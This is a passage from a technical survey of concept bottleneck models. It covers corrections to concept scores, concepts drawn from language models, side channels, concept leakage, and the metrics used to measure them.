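The independent model was slightly worse than the other two before any corrections and better than both after all ten, as its training would suggest. A joint model with λ set to 0.01 got slightly worse when corrected. Its concept scores no longer closely matched the concepts they were named after, so replacing them with the true values gave its label predictor the wrong inputs. The same λ had been suitable for the birds, so a value that works on one dataset can fail on another.

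Replacing the knee model's three-layer label predictor with a weighted sum made corrections less effective, even though accuracy before correction was similar. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. If the result holds more widely, a designer may have to choose between a label predictor that people can read and one that makes their corrections more effective.

On the bird images, Koh and colleagues corrected related concepts together, since someone who looks at a wing can report its color in one answer. It took several such answers to produce a large gain, partly because the simulation supplied them in random order and many were irrelevant to the bird shown. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) compares ways of intervening on independent and joint models and reports similar findings for both.

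The sequential and joint bird models were also difficult to correct because their label predictors use raw scores, which can be any number. The models convert these scores to probabilities only for display. A probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite raw score, so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores in the training data for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent." A joint model that used the probabilities directly was easier to correct, but before correction it misidentified 22.4% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that used raw scores.

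The gains for birds are probably too optimistic. The simulated expert never made a mistake and gave the standard answer for the species whenever the relevant part was visible. Since each species has its own list of 112 labels, every answer also helped to reveal the species. A real birdwatcher would report what the photograph shows, which differs from the standard list for about one concept in five. Saralajew and colleagues describe a related problem, though they didn't test interventions. If the score for "curved beak" depends on other signs of the species, the label predictor will have learned to use it as evidence of the species. Someone who looks only at the beak and corrects the score is then entering a number with a different meaning. The simulation also can't show whether doctors would make better decisions with a CBM. Testing that requires experiments with people.

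### Concepts from a language model

Recording 112 concepts for thousands of photographs is expensive, and few datasets have such records. Oikarinen and colleagues replace the human labels with the output of two other models. One is GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. The other is CLIP, also from OpenAI, which converts images and text to vectors so that an image and a matching description have similar vectors. Their label-free CBM works as follows:

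1. Ask GPT-3 for the most important features for recognizing each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to.
2. Delete suggestions that are longer than 30 characters, nearly repeat another suggestion, or match no training images well. Also delete any that nearly repeat a class name, since "it is a cat because it is a cat" explains nothing.
3. Use CLIP to score every training image for every remaining concept. For each concept, train a linear formula on the internal values of an existing network so that its output follows CLIP's scores. The comparison cubes both sets of scores, so the images that show a concept most strongly count the most. Drop concepts whose formulas follow CLIP poorly on separate images.
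4. Train a sparse label predictor with about 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

The method gave the first CBM for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Concepts | Ordinary network | Label-free CBM | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) | 128 | 88.8% | 86.4% | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | 824 | 70.1% | 65.1% | 5.0 |
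| CUB | 211 | 76.7% | 74.3% | 2.4 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,202 | 48.6% | 43.7% | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1% | 72.0% | 4.2 |

Part of the accuracy gap comes from limiting the number of weights. An ordinary network with an equally sparse last layer reached 74.4% on ImageNet, so sparsity accounts for almost half of the loss there.

Oikarinen and colleagues describe a model that labeled a photograph of a strainer "poke bonnet," a kind of hat. The concept "a hat" had a score of 2.70, and they intervened by setting it to zero, which corrected the label. Scores in this model count standard deviations from the average, so zero means that the photograph is as hat-like as the average training image, not that it contains no hat.

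They also edited the label predictor itself. When the model labeled a grasshopper a cricket, they raised the weight of "a green color" for grasshoppers and lowered it for crickets. Five such edits fixed 38 predictions on separate images but made 17 correct ones wrong. Unlike an intervention, an edit affects predictions on every later image, so someone has to check its side effects.

In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) present a similar method called LaBo. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, and another language model splits them into short phrases. LaBo then selects 50 phrases per class, favoring those that match few other classes and that together cover different aspects of the class's appearance. Each concept's score is the similarity CLIP computes between the phrase and the image, so LaBo doesn't need to train a concept predictor.

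Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with a linear classifier that uses CLIP's image vectors directly. Averaged over 11 datasets, LaBo was 85.7% accurate with all the training data, and the linear classifier 87.4%. With one training image per class, LaBo was more accurate (63.4% versus 51.7%), because GPT-3's descriptions supplied information that a single image could not. On CUB with all the data, LaBo was 71.8% accurate and the linear classifier 75.5%.

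These accuracies are not directly comparable across papers because each paper starts from a different network, so the gap between each model and its own unrestricted network is more informative. On CUB, the gap was 2.4 points for the best of Koh and colleagues' models, which used human concept labels. It was also 2.4 points for the label-free CBM, and 3.7 points for LaBo. However, CLIP was trained on many photographs of birds, and Oikarinen and colleagues still recommend human labels for specialized data such as medical images, where CLIP may perform poorly.

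### Concepts chosen to match a black box

Another approach finds the concepts inside a network and names them later. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts another network's internal values into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains a linear classifier on such features and reports that it almost always beat the label-free CBM and LaBo when all three used the same underlying network, even though its features had not been selected for the task.

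The drawback is that such lists contain thousands of features. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, shorten the list by distillation, which means training one model to match the outputs of another. The "teacher" is a small black-box network. In each round, the method does the following:

1. Find the inputs on which the CBM differs most from the teacher.
2. Find the parts of those inputs that matter to the teacher's output but not to the CBM's.
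3. Among the features active in those parts, add the one that best accounts for the remaining difference, then retrain the CBM.

In one run, the eleventh round added a feature for toothed chains, which improved chainsaw recognition. The table shows how many concepts the method kept and compares its accuracy with the teacher's. Accuracy is averaged over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

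| Dataset | Concepts kept | Difference from the teacher, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 easy classes) | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dogs-10 (breeds) | 37 | −1.8 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 76 | −0.3 |
| Machines-15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Flowers-102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 447 | −2.2 |

When classifying news articles by topic, the method kept about 94 concepts and was 90.4% accurate, 0.2 points below its teacher. It also trains the label predictor to work with only the first few concepts, so easy images need fewer. Two concepts were enough to identify a gorilla in one image with more than 90% confidence, while an image of a polar bear needed 14 to reach 95%.

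The small gaps are encouraging, but the teacher is only a two-layer network on top of a fixed network, and a network trained fully for the task might do better. Stammer and colleagues also disclose that AI tools wrote and ran code for the method and the methods it was compared with, and that they did not systematically test all of that code. Other researchers need to confirm differences of a point or less.

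The method also copies the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher identifies a skin disease from a ruler in the photograph, the method will look for a feature that responds to rulers. Stammer and colleagues argue that people would notice this more easily among a few dozen concepts than among thousands. That depends on the concepts being named correctly. An automated agent names them at the end by testing what each feature responds to. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the names, but did not require this in their own experiments.

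### Wrong and meaningless concepts

A language model can suggest concepts that are true but not visible in an image. LaBo's most heavily weighted phrases for flowers included "named after the city of barberton" and a statement that water lilies appear in artworks. Others were false, such as a scientific name for the Barberton daisy that belongs to the dandelion. None of these can be seen in a photograph, but CLIP still gives every phrase a score for every image.

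Yang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge the five most heavily weighted concepts for 20 classes in each dataset. On average, the workers thought a concept described only 24% of the images from its own class. They thought the concept applied to 14% of the ten images that CLIP scored highest for it. About 5% of the concepts were not visual, 8% made no sense, and 10% contained words the workers did not know.

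Yang and colleagues call their concepts largely factual and recognizable to CLIP, but these averages do little to support that claim. Low-resolution images in two of the datasets explain part of the problem. The selection method may also contribute, since randomly chosen phrases applied to 22.5% of CLIP's top images. Distinctive phrases tend to be specific, and CLIP matches specific phrases less reliably.

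A CBM's accuracy in classifying images doesn't show that its concepts are meaningful. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts in linear CBMs with random strings such as "yeoxs" and still got more than 85% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet, and terms from Roman law also worked.

In a label-free CBM, each concept score is a weighted sum of the network's internal values, and each label score is a weighted sum of the concept scores. Suppose the internal value a is high for images with fur, and b is high for images with wheels. If one meaningless concept has the score a + b and another has a − b, then half of the first score plus half of the second is a. The label predictor can therefore recover the signal for fur from two concepts whose names are unrelated to fur. With enough concepts, it can recover every internal value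 this way, so the CBM can make the same predictions as a linear classifier with no concepts.

Tapli and colleagues remove this shortcut by adding a common step in deep networks to the concept predictor, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They then recover some of the lost accuracy by training the label predictor partly to match a linear classifier on the same network. Before training, they also check whether the concepts are relevant. A relevant set should give each image a few scores that stand out, while random strings give more even scores. Replacing negative numbers makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular score measures the concept it is named after. Tapli and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely replace their concepts with irrelevant ones and retrain. If accuracy barely changes, the original accuracy is not evidence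 that the concepts mattered.

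## Concept models with extra channels to recover accuracy

Many newer concept models add a side channel for information that their concepts leave out. This often recovers most of the lost accuracy, but the designs differ in how much of the model a reader can still inspect and how much intervening on the concepts still changes the prediction.

### Incomplete concept sets

Suppose two species of sparrow both have a striped chest, patterned sides and a white throat, and differ only in the length of their bills. The sparrow model from the previous section uses three concepts: striped chest, plain sides and white throat. A perfect concept predictor gives both species the scores 1, 0 and 1, so any label predictor must give them the same label. If the two species are equally common, it will be wrong about at least half of these birds. If they are two of ten equally common species, the model can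 be at most 90% accurate.

A concept set is complete if someone who knows all the concepts would learn nothing more about the label from the image. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes this condition as

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

Here I is the mutual information, or how much seeing the image X reduces uncertainty about the label Y for someone who already knows the concepts C. A choice between two equally likely species is one bit of uncertainty. A fifth of the birds in the ten-species collection involve this choice, so the missing information averages 0.2 bits per bird.

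Espinosa Zarlenga argues that most real concept sets are incomplete, because concepts are expensive to record and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. The paper also points out that label-free CBMs are still less accurate than ordinary networks. This is weaker evidence of incompleteness, because almost half of the label-free CBM's accuracy loss on ImageNet came from limiting the number of weights.

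*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of deleting concepts from two datasets. The paper cuts the bird concepts in CUB from 112 to 22, and the concepts in AwA2, which has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, from 85 to 9. The strict model below turns every concept score into a 0 or a 1.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
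|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict CBM | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |
| Black box | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |

With nine animal concepts, even a classifier given their true values is far less accurate than the black box, so the missing concepts seriously limit accuracy. With 22 bird concepts, a classifier given the true values would beat the black box. The strict model's 47.9% therefore also reflects errors in its predicted concepts, which probably do more harm when there are fewer other concepts to compensate. The black box doesn't use concepts, so its drop on the birds must come from some other difference between the two setups.

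### Unnamed units

A hybrid CBM adds extra units to the bottleneck. Training pushes each named unit to match its concept but adjusts the extra units only to improve the label. With one extra unit z, the sparrow formula might become

log-odds of species A = −1 + 2 × striped chest − 1.5 × plain sides + 1 × white throat + 3 × z

The concepts and the constant add up to 2.0 for both of the similar species. If z is 1 for birds of species A and −1 for birds of species B, the log-odds are 5.0 and −1.0, so the model can tell them apart. A reader can see that the difference comes from z, but not whether z measures the bill, the background of the photograph or something else.

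An intervention changes only the named concept. If a birdwatcher corrects "striped chest" from 0.2 to 1, the log-odds rise by 1.6, as they would in the strict model. But for a bird with a white throat, patterned sides and a z of −1, they rise from −2.6 to −1.0, which is still negative, so the label stays the same. Training may also give the concepts small weights, because the extra units can identify the species by themselves.

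Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) found in *Concept Embedding Models* that hybrid CBMs, which have extra units, could match ordinary networks in accuracy, but correcting their concepts had little effect. After several corrections, simple CBMs without the extra units were more accurate than the hybrids.

CBM-AUC, another design with unnamed units, also computes a new set of weights for every image. A reader can check the weighted sum for one photograph, but a striped chest may count toward a species in one photograph and against it in another. The effect of intervening on a concept therefore also varies from image to image.

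### A residual added to the score

A post-hoc CBM builds its concept scores from the internal values of a network that someone has already trained. Its hybrid version, PCBM-h, adds a second predictor that uses those internal values directly:

label score = weighted sum of concept scores + residual

The residual is a single number for each label. A reader can still inspect every concept's weight and compare the concepts' contribution to a score with the residual's. If the concepts contribute +2.0 and the residual contributes −3.0, the residual determines the answer, and nothing in the model explains the −3.0.

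Intervening to correct a concept changes the weighted sum by the usual amount but does not change the residual. The correction therefore works well when the residual is small, but may make no difference when it is large.

Other residual models pass the concepts and the extra numbers together through a neural network. The reader can then no longer see the separate contributions either, and the effect of correcting a concept depends on the extra numbers.

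### Two vectors for each concept

A concept embedding model (CEM) puts the additional information inside the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed it as follows:

1. For each concept, compute two vectors from the image, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent."
2. Compute a score p between 0 and 1 from the two vectors, and train it to match the recorded concept.
3. Mix the vectors according to the score: c = p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻.
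4. Join the mixed vectors of all the concepts into one long list and give it to the label predictor, which is usually a weighted sum.

For a bird of species A, the vectors for "striped chest" might be c⁺ = (2, 1) and c⁻ = (0, −1). With a score of 0.2, the mixture is (0.4, −0.6). A birdwatcher who sees the stripes sets the score to 1, and the mixture becomes (2, 1).

For a bird of species B, c⁺ might be (2, −1). Both birds have a score of 1 for "striped chest," but the second number in the vector differs, and the label predictor can use it to separate the species. The vector labeled "striped chest" is carrying information about the bill.

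A reader can inspect the scores but can't tell how much each one affects the label, because that depends on vectors that change with every image. With 112 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, the label predictor receives 1,792 numbers. An intervention replaces a mixture with one of the two vectors, and any other information in that vector still reaches the label predictor.

During training, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues randomly replaced each score with the recorded value 25% of the time. This taught the label predictor to work with corrected concepts and made later corrections more effective. On a set of celebrity photographs with only six concepts and 256 classes, CEM was about 5 points more accurate than a network trained without concepts.

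CEM also tolerated a few wrong corrections better than simple CBMs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that even the vector for the wrong state contains useful information about the label. That protects users from their own mistakes, but it also lets information bypass the score. The next section covers tests on CUB that examine how much information does so.

CEM doesn't always use the extra information well. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested it on artificial robots whose foot shape was missing from the concepts. For robots with types of feet not seen in training, a simple classifier could recover the foot shape from CEM's vectors with 99% accuracy. But a classifier fitted to robots with familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, so the vectors did not represent foot shape consistently. Even after perfect corrections of the available concepts, neither CEM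 nor two other models with extra information beat an ordinary network.

### Corrections that reach the side channel

Marcou and colleagues let a correction change the residual as well. Their model treats the raw scores of concepts and residual units as random quantities that may rise and fall together, and it estimates their covariances for each image. With one concept and one residual unit, the rule for updating the residual's expected value is

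new residual = old residual + (covariance / variance of the concept) × change in the concept

If the covariance is 0.5 and the variance is 1, raising the concept's raw score by 3 raises the residual by 1.5.

With 22 bird concepts, this model was 68.2% accurate before any corrections, compared with 64.8% for CEM and 47.9% for the strict model. With nine animal concepts, this model was 91.8% accurate and CEM was 91.9% accurate, both about 23 points above the strict model.

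The covariances alone did not keep corrections effective. When Marcou and colleagues increased the residual units from 20 to 500, correcting the bird concepts barely changed accuracy. They solved this by adding a training penalty for labels that are still wrong after all the concepts are set to their true values. With the penalty, the 500-unit model responded to corrections about as well as the 20-unit one. The 20-unit model exceeded 90% accuracy when all 22 concepts were corrected, compared with 84.9% for a linear classifier that uses only those concepts.

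Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed a similar training goal, and argues that extra information can be harmless if the model remains accurate and responds to corrections. Critics object that readers can't reconstruct a prediction that depends on unnamed information. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are incomplete, no concept model can fully explain its predictions. This seems too strong. A strict model with scores of 0 or 1 and a readable label predictor would confuse the two sparrows, but a reader could trace exactly how it got from the concepts to the wrong answer.

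### Measuring reliance on the side channel

Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still depend heavily on its side channel. To measure this dependence, they first describe all these designs with one formula:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) × p(z | x) × p(y | c, z)

Here x is the image, c the concepts, z the side channel and y the label, and the sum covers all values of c and z. The side channel z is the list of unnamed units in a hybrid CBM, the residual in PCBM-h, and the pair of vectors for every concept in CEM. Most of these models compute one c and one z for each image, so the formula reduces to a single run of the label predictor.

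The model can also run in "bottleneck mode," in which z no longer depends on the image. For example, z can be fixed at its average over the training images. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of predictions that stay the same in this mode.

In the sparrow example, the average z is 0 if the two species are equally common. Bottleneck mode gives every bird log-odds of 2.0 and labels it species A. The label stays the same for birds of species A and changes for birds of species B, so the SIS is 50%.

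An SIS measured on a limited test set is uncertain. For an SIS of 60% on 1,000 images, Debot and Marra give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they cite gives about 56% to 64%.

The score can also mislead when one label is very common. Suppose a model relies entirely on its side channel and predicts "healthy" for 95% of patients. In bottleneck mode it may predict "healthy" for everyone, which gives an SIS of 95% even though the original predictions didn't depend on the concepts. Calculating the SIS separately for each predicted label would reveal the problem.

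An older measure, the completeness score, estimates how much of the available information about the label is in the concepts. Debot and Marra describe a model whose only non-zero weight is on an unnamed unit that repeats information from the concepts. Its completeness score is perfect, although a reader learns nothing from the concept weights. The SIS would usually detect this problem, because the model's predictions change when the unit stops varying.

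### Penalizing the side channel

Debot and Marra use the difference between the two modes as a training penalty:

label loss + α × concept loss + β × difference between the two modes' predictions

A larger β makes the model rely less on the side channel. Without the penalty, all the tested models relied substantially on the side channel, sometimes even when the concepts contained all the information needed for the task.

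On the celebrity photographs, they trained a linear model with unnamed units to predict attributes such as "young." The most accurate version without the penalty scored 84.94%, and many of its largest weights were on unnamed units. The most accurate version with the penalty scored 84.75%, and its large weights were on concepts such as gray hair. The loss was only 0.19 percentage points, but this version was chosen for its accuracy, and stronger penalties can reduce accuracy more.

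The penalty also made corrections more effective. It reduced reliance on the side channel more than either switching the channel off at random during training or training the concept part to predict the label by itself.

A side channel can also make up for a label predictor that is too simple. In one of Debot and Marra's tasks, a model predicts the sum of two handwritten digits, with the identity of each digit as the concepts. The concepts are complete, but a linear predictor that makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each sum can't predict every sum correctly from them. To recognize a sum of 1, it must accept (0, 1) and (1, 0) and reject (0, 0) and (1, 1). The scores of the two accepted pairs add up to the same total as those of the two rejected pairs, because both sets contain the same digits in the same positions. So the accepted pairs can't both have positive scores while the rejected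 pairs both have negative ones.

The linear models were accurate on this task only when they relied on the side channel. Models with a neural network as the label predictor could be accurate without it, but people can't interpret that network. Debot and Marra did better by giving a rule-based model rules from a decision tree, which made it almost perfectly accurate with hardly any reliance on the side channel.

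### Accurate models with imprecise concepts

A model without a side channel can still recover accuracy at its readers' expense, by using concepts that help to identify the label but are absent from the image. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, combine three quantities to detect this:

- accuracy (A), the share of correct labels
- sparsity (S), the share of concepts that are inactive for an image, on average
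- precision (P), the share of active concepts that are really present

Clarity is their harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3 / (1/A + 1/S + 1/P)

The harmonic mean is low if any one of the three is low. With values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 but Clarity is 0.25.

Panousis and Marcos tested models on CUB using all 312 attributes and the crowdworkers' records for each photograph. Their own models learn which concepts to switch on for each image. One version takes its concept scores from CLIP, and another from a predictor trained on those records.

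| Model | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own model, trained concept predictor | 77.5% | 96.6% | 53.8% | 0.72 |
| Own model, CLIP scores, most accurate version | 83.2% | 83.7% | 15.3% | 0.33 |
| Standard CBM | 61.7% | 93.6% | 65.3% | 0.63 |
| Label-free CBM | 70.1% | 96.2% | 16.9% | 0.35 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 55.5% | 83.2% | 10.9% | 0.25 |

The most accurate model activates about 51 concepts per photograph, about 8 of them correct. The model with the trained predictor activates about 11, about 6 of them correct. In two photographs that Panousis and Marcos show, the workers had marked 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes, so choosing attributes at random would give a precision of about 9%, which the post-hoc CBM barely exceeds.

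The Clarity figure for the standard CBM looks like an error. The formula gives 0.71 from the three components in its row, so the standard CBM almost ties with Panousis and Marcos's best model. Panousis and Marcos acknowledge that the label-free and post-hoc methods were designed for much larger sets of concepts. And since the workers' records are noisy, some concepts that count as wrong may be visible in the photograph.

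In one study, 50 people saw a model's active concepts and judged whether its label was right. Average trust in a model correlated at 0.97 with Clarity, 0.94 with precision alone and −0.47 with accuracy. The reported significance levels imply that these correlations rest on only eight models, which is too few to show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does.

### Distillation without a side channel

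Tapli and colleagues train the label predictor partly to match a "teacher," a linear classifier on the same image network, instead of adding a side channel. A recorded label contains only "species A," while the teacher might assign 70% probability to species A and 25% to a similar species, so the label predictor also learns which wrong answers are nearly right.

| Dataset | CBM | CBM with distillation | Teacher |
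|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 82.3% | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| Places365 | 33.6% | 35.4% | 47.3% |

Distillation closed about a third of the gap on ImageNet and an eighth on Places365. It can help a label predictor make better use of its concepts, but it can't supply information the concepts lack. If two sparrows have identical concept scores, the model must give them the same label, however good the teacher is. AnyBottle avoids this limit by using its teacher to find additional concepts.

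The source of the concept scores mattered more. On ImageNet, with the same image network, Tapli and colleagues' CBM was 85.6% accurate when trained on concept scores from a model called SAIL and 90.1% when trained on scores from SigLIP. With SigLIP and a stronger image network, it reached 96.1%, compared with 96.6% for the linear classifier.

Designers may therefore be able to close most of the gap without a side channel. But Tapli and colleagues caution that researchers still need to check distilled models for concept leakage.

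### Choosing how much to let through

Before adding a side channel, a designer can train several label predictors on the recorded concepts and compare them with a black box:

- If a small decision tree does much better than a weighted sum, the label predictor was too simple, and the tree may be enough.
- If the recorded concepts give good results but the predicted ones don't, the concept predictor needs better training or a stronger image network.
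- If even flexible label predictors fall well short of the black box, concepts are probably missing. Adding named ones keeps the whole bottleneck readable.

If a gap remains, the designer can add a side channel and train the model with several values of β, from zero to high enough that the model barely uses the side channel. Plotting accuracy against SIS shows how much accuracy the model loses as it relies less on the side channel. A hospital might accept a one-point loss in accuracy to raise the SIS from 60% to 95%, while a photo-sorting app might not.

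The SIS can't detect concepts that are wrong or carry hidden information, and Clarity can't detect a side channel that overrides precise concepts. A designer therefore needs to measure both the SIS and concept precision, and to test how accuracy changes when people correct the concepts.

The designer can also keep both modes in the finished model and run them on every image. If their predictions agree, the concepts alone are enough to produce the label, and a user can follow that calculation if the label predictor is readable. If the predictions disagree, the system can display a warning that the answer depends on information outside the named concepts.

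## What concept scores really contain

Even after a designer removes every side channel from a concept bottleneck model (CBM), its concept scores can still carry hidden information. Concept leakage is information about the label that a concept score carries beyond what the concept means. It can make a CBM more accurate than its concepts allow, and it can cause the model to predict the wrong label when someone corrects a concept score to its true value.

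### Information in the decimals

Suppose two species of sparrow both have a striped chest. The concept predictor usually gives photographs of species A a score of 0.97 for "striped chest" and photographs of species B a score of 0.91, perhaps because A's stripes are darker. A reader would take both scores to mean that the stripes are present. But the label predictor can use the formula

log-odds of species A = 100 × (score − 0.94)

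This gives +3 for the first score and −3 for the second, so the model assigns 95% probability to the right species each time. The true concept is the same for both species, so a label predictor given only the true concept could do no better than chance.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) uses information theory to analyze leakage. In Espinosa Zarlenga's summary, the paper distinguishes two kinds. In task leakage, a concept's score reveals more about the label than the true concept does, as in the sparrow example. In inter-concept leakage, the score reveals more about another concept than the true concept does, for example if the score for "striped chest" also indicates the length of the bill.

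On real data, researchers can only estimate these quantities. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) therefore constructs artificial data, where the researcher chooses how much of the label depends on information outside the concepts.

### How researchers found it

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested a model on a task where the true concept labels could not help. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5." The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. A label predictor that used the true concepts would be right 50% of the time. One that used the concept predictor's probabilities was right 69% of the time, even though the concept predictor was trained before the odd-or-even task was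 introduced.

The probability a model gives the concept "4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4." A digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a slightly higher probability than one that looks nothing like it, so the scores roughly indicate where each image lies among the others. The scores correlated with position along the direction in which the images varied most (−0.72 and −0.67), and that position alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

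Mahinpei and colleagues point out that, even if such a model's score for "increased tremors" is a good predictor of Parkinson's disease, a doctor can't conclude from this that tremors and the disease are correlated in the data.

In another of their experiments, each case had three independent numbers, and the label was whether at least two of them were positive. A network given the true signs of the first two numbers reached an AUC of 0.875. It could do no better, because the third number decides the label whenever the first two have different signs. A jointly trained CBM with only those two concepts reached 0.999, and each of its two scores could predict the missing third sign with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding an unnamed unit for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the unit didn't reliably encode the third sign and sometimes contained information about the other two.

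*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* found a similar effect in knee X-rays by training models with a single concept each. A label predictor given the true value of one concept had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. Jointly trained CBMs with the same single concept had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. Independent and sequential models had errors much closer to those of the predictor given the true concept.

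The same paper used saliency maps to check which pixels affected each bird concept. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for leg color missed the leg. This also happened with independent training. However, the paper acknowledges that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept models.

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez described how training the label predictor on predicted concept probabilities makes the labels more accurate but corrupts the concept predictions and makes corrections less effective. They name an insufficient set of concepts as one of the causes. They also introduced the hard CBM, which rounds every predicted concept to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it.

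### When rounding fails

Rounding removes the leakage in the sparrow example because 0.97 and 0.91 both become 1. It also worked in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), which used artificial datasets whose concepts were unrelated to the label. A CBM with unrounded scores was still highly accurate, and that accuracy could only come from leakage. With rounded scores, accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected without leakage.

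But many rounded scores together can still carry a lot of information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digit images than they had expected. Similarly, ten straight lines can divide a sheet of paper into as many as 56 regions, and knowing which side of each line a point is on is enough to tell which region it is in.

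Rounding concept scores to 0 or 1 also does little to hide the label if the concept predictor has learned to recognize it first. In the CUB bird dataset, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so a network can recognize the species and then output its standard list of concepts. That list would still identify the species even if every score were exactly 0 or 1.

### The missing bottleneck

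*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss rewards a score for containing all the information about its concept, a property called sufficiency, but nothing in the objective penalizes the score for containing other information. In the worst case, a raw score could encode the entire image and still predict its concept perfectly.

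A score that contains only its concept is called minimal. The condition is

I(Z; X | C) = 0

where Z is the raw score, X is the image and C is the true concept. It means that for someone who already knows whether the chest is striped, seeing the photograph would not help to predict the score. The sparrow scores violate this condition, because the photograph shows which species the bird is, and the species determines whether the score is near 0.97 or 0.91.

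Almudévar and colleagues enforce the condition with an extra penalty. In its simplest form, training minimizes

label loss + β × concept loss + γ × sum of (raw score − target)²

The target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Probabilities of 0.97 and 0.91 correspond to raw scores of about 3.5 and 2.3, which give penalties of about 0.2 and 0.5. Moving both raw scores to 3 removes both penalties and the difference between the species. Training also adds random noise to the raw scores, so the label predictor can't easily use any small differences that remain. When a person reports a striped chest, the model sets the raw score to 3, the same value as the training target for birds with stripes.

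The table shows results for CUB and for Shapes3D, a set of artificial scenes in which the label is an object's shape. "Outside information" is how much the model's internal scores reduce uncertainty about selected factors outside the concept set, as a share of the total uncertainty about those factors. The factors are the floor and wall colors in Shapes3D and, in CUB, bird attributes that the researchers left out of the concept set.

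| Model | Shapes3D, outside information | Shapes3D, accuracy | CUB, outside information | CUB, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 18.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 15.8% | 100% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Minimal CBM, small γ | 2.5% | 100% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal CBM, large γ | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The concepts in Shapes3D contain almost no information about the object's shape, so a model without leakage should achieve only about 30% accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues argue that such a drop in accuracy is not a fault, since the other models relied on leaked information for their accuracy. The penalty reduced concept accuracy only slightly: on CUB it was 95.8% with a large γ and 96.3% for the standard CBM.

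However, their measure can miss leakage because it covers only the colors of the floor and walls. With a small γ, the minimal CBM classifies every shape correctly, so its scores must contain a lot of information about shape. Yet the measured outside information is only 2.5%, because the leaked information was about something other than those colors.

The penalty also has a limited effect on CUB, where accuracy stays at 73.5% even with a large γ. The penalty removes information beyond the recorded concept labels. If those labels are the same for every photograph of a species, a score can match its label perfectly and still come from recognizing the species. Checking for this requires a different test, which examines the evidence behind each score.

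### What probes recover from the scores

Saralajew and colleagues investigated where CBMs and CEMs get their accuracy on CUB, because CBMs commonly reach 70% or more while the crowdworkers' records support only 37.5%. The extra accuracy could come from information that bypasses the concept scores, or from scores that depend on something other than the visible concept.

To look for a bypass, they trained linear probes to predict the species. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a finished model's internal numbers, without changing the model, to find out what information those numbers contain. If a probe that uses only the concept scores is much less accurate than the model, the model probably relies on something other than the scores. For CEM, which gives its label predictor a vector for each concept, they also trained a probe on the vectors.

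| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, one list per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| CBM, one list per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | |
| CEM, records for each photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| CBM, records for each photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | |

With species lists, 7.2 points of CEM's accuracy can't be recovered from its scores. With records for each photograph, the gap is 15.3 points. The probe on the vectors comes close to CEM's accuracy or slightly exceeds it, so the vectors contain the missing information.

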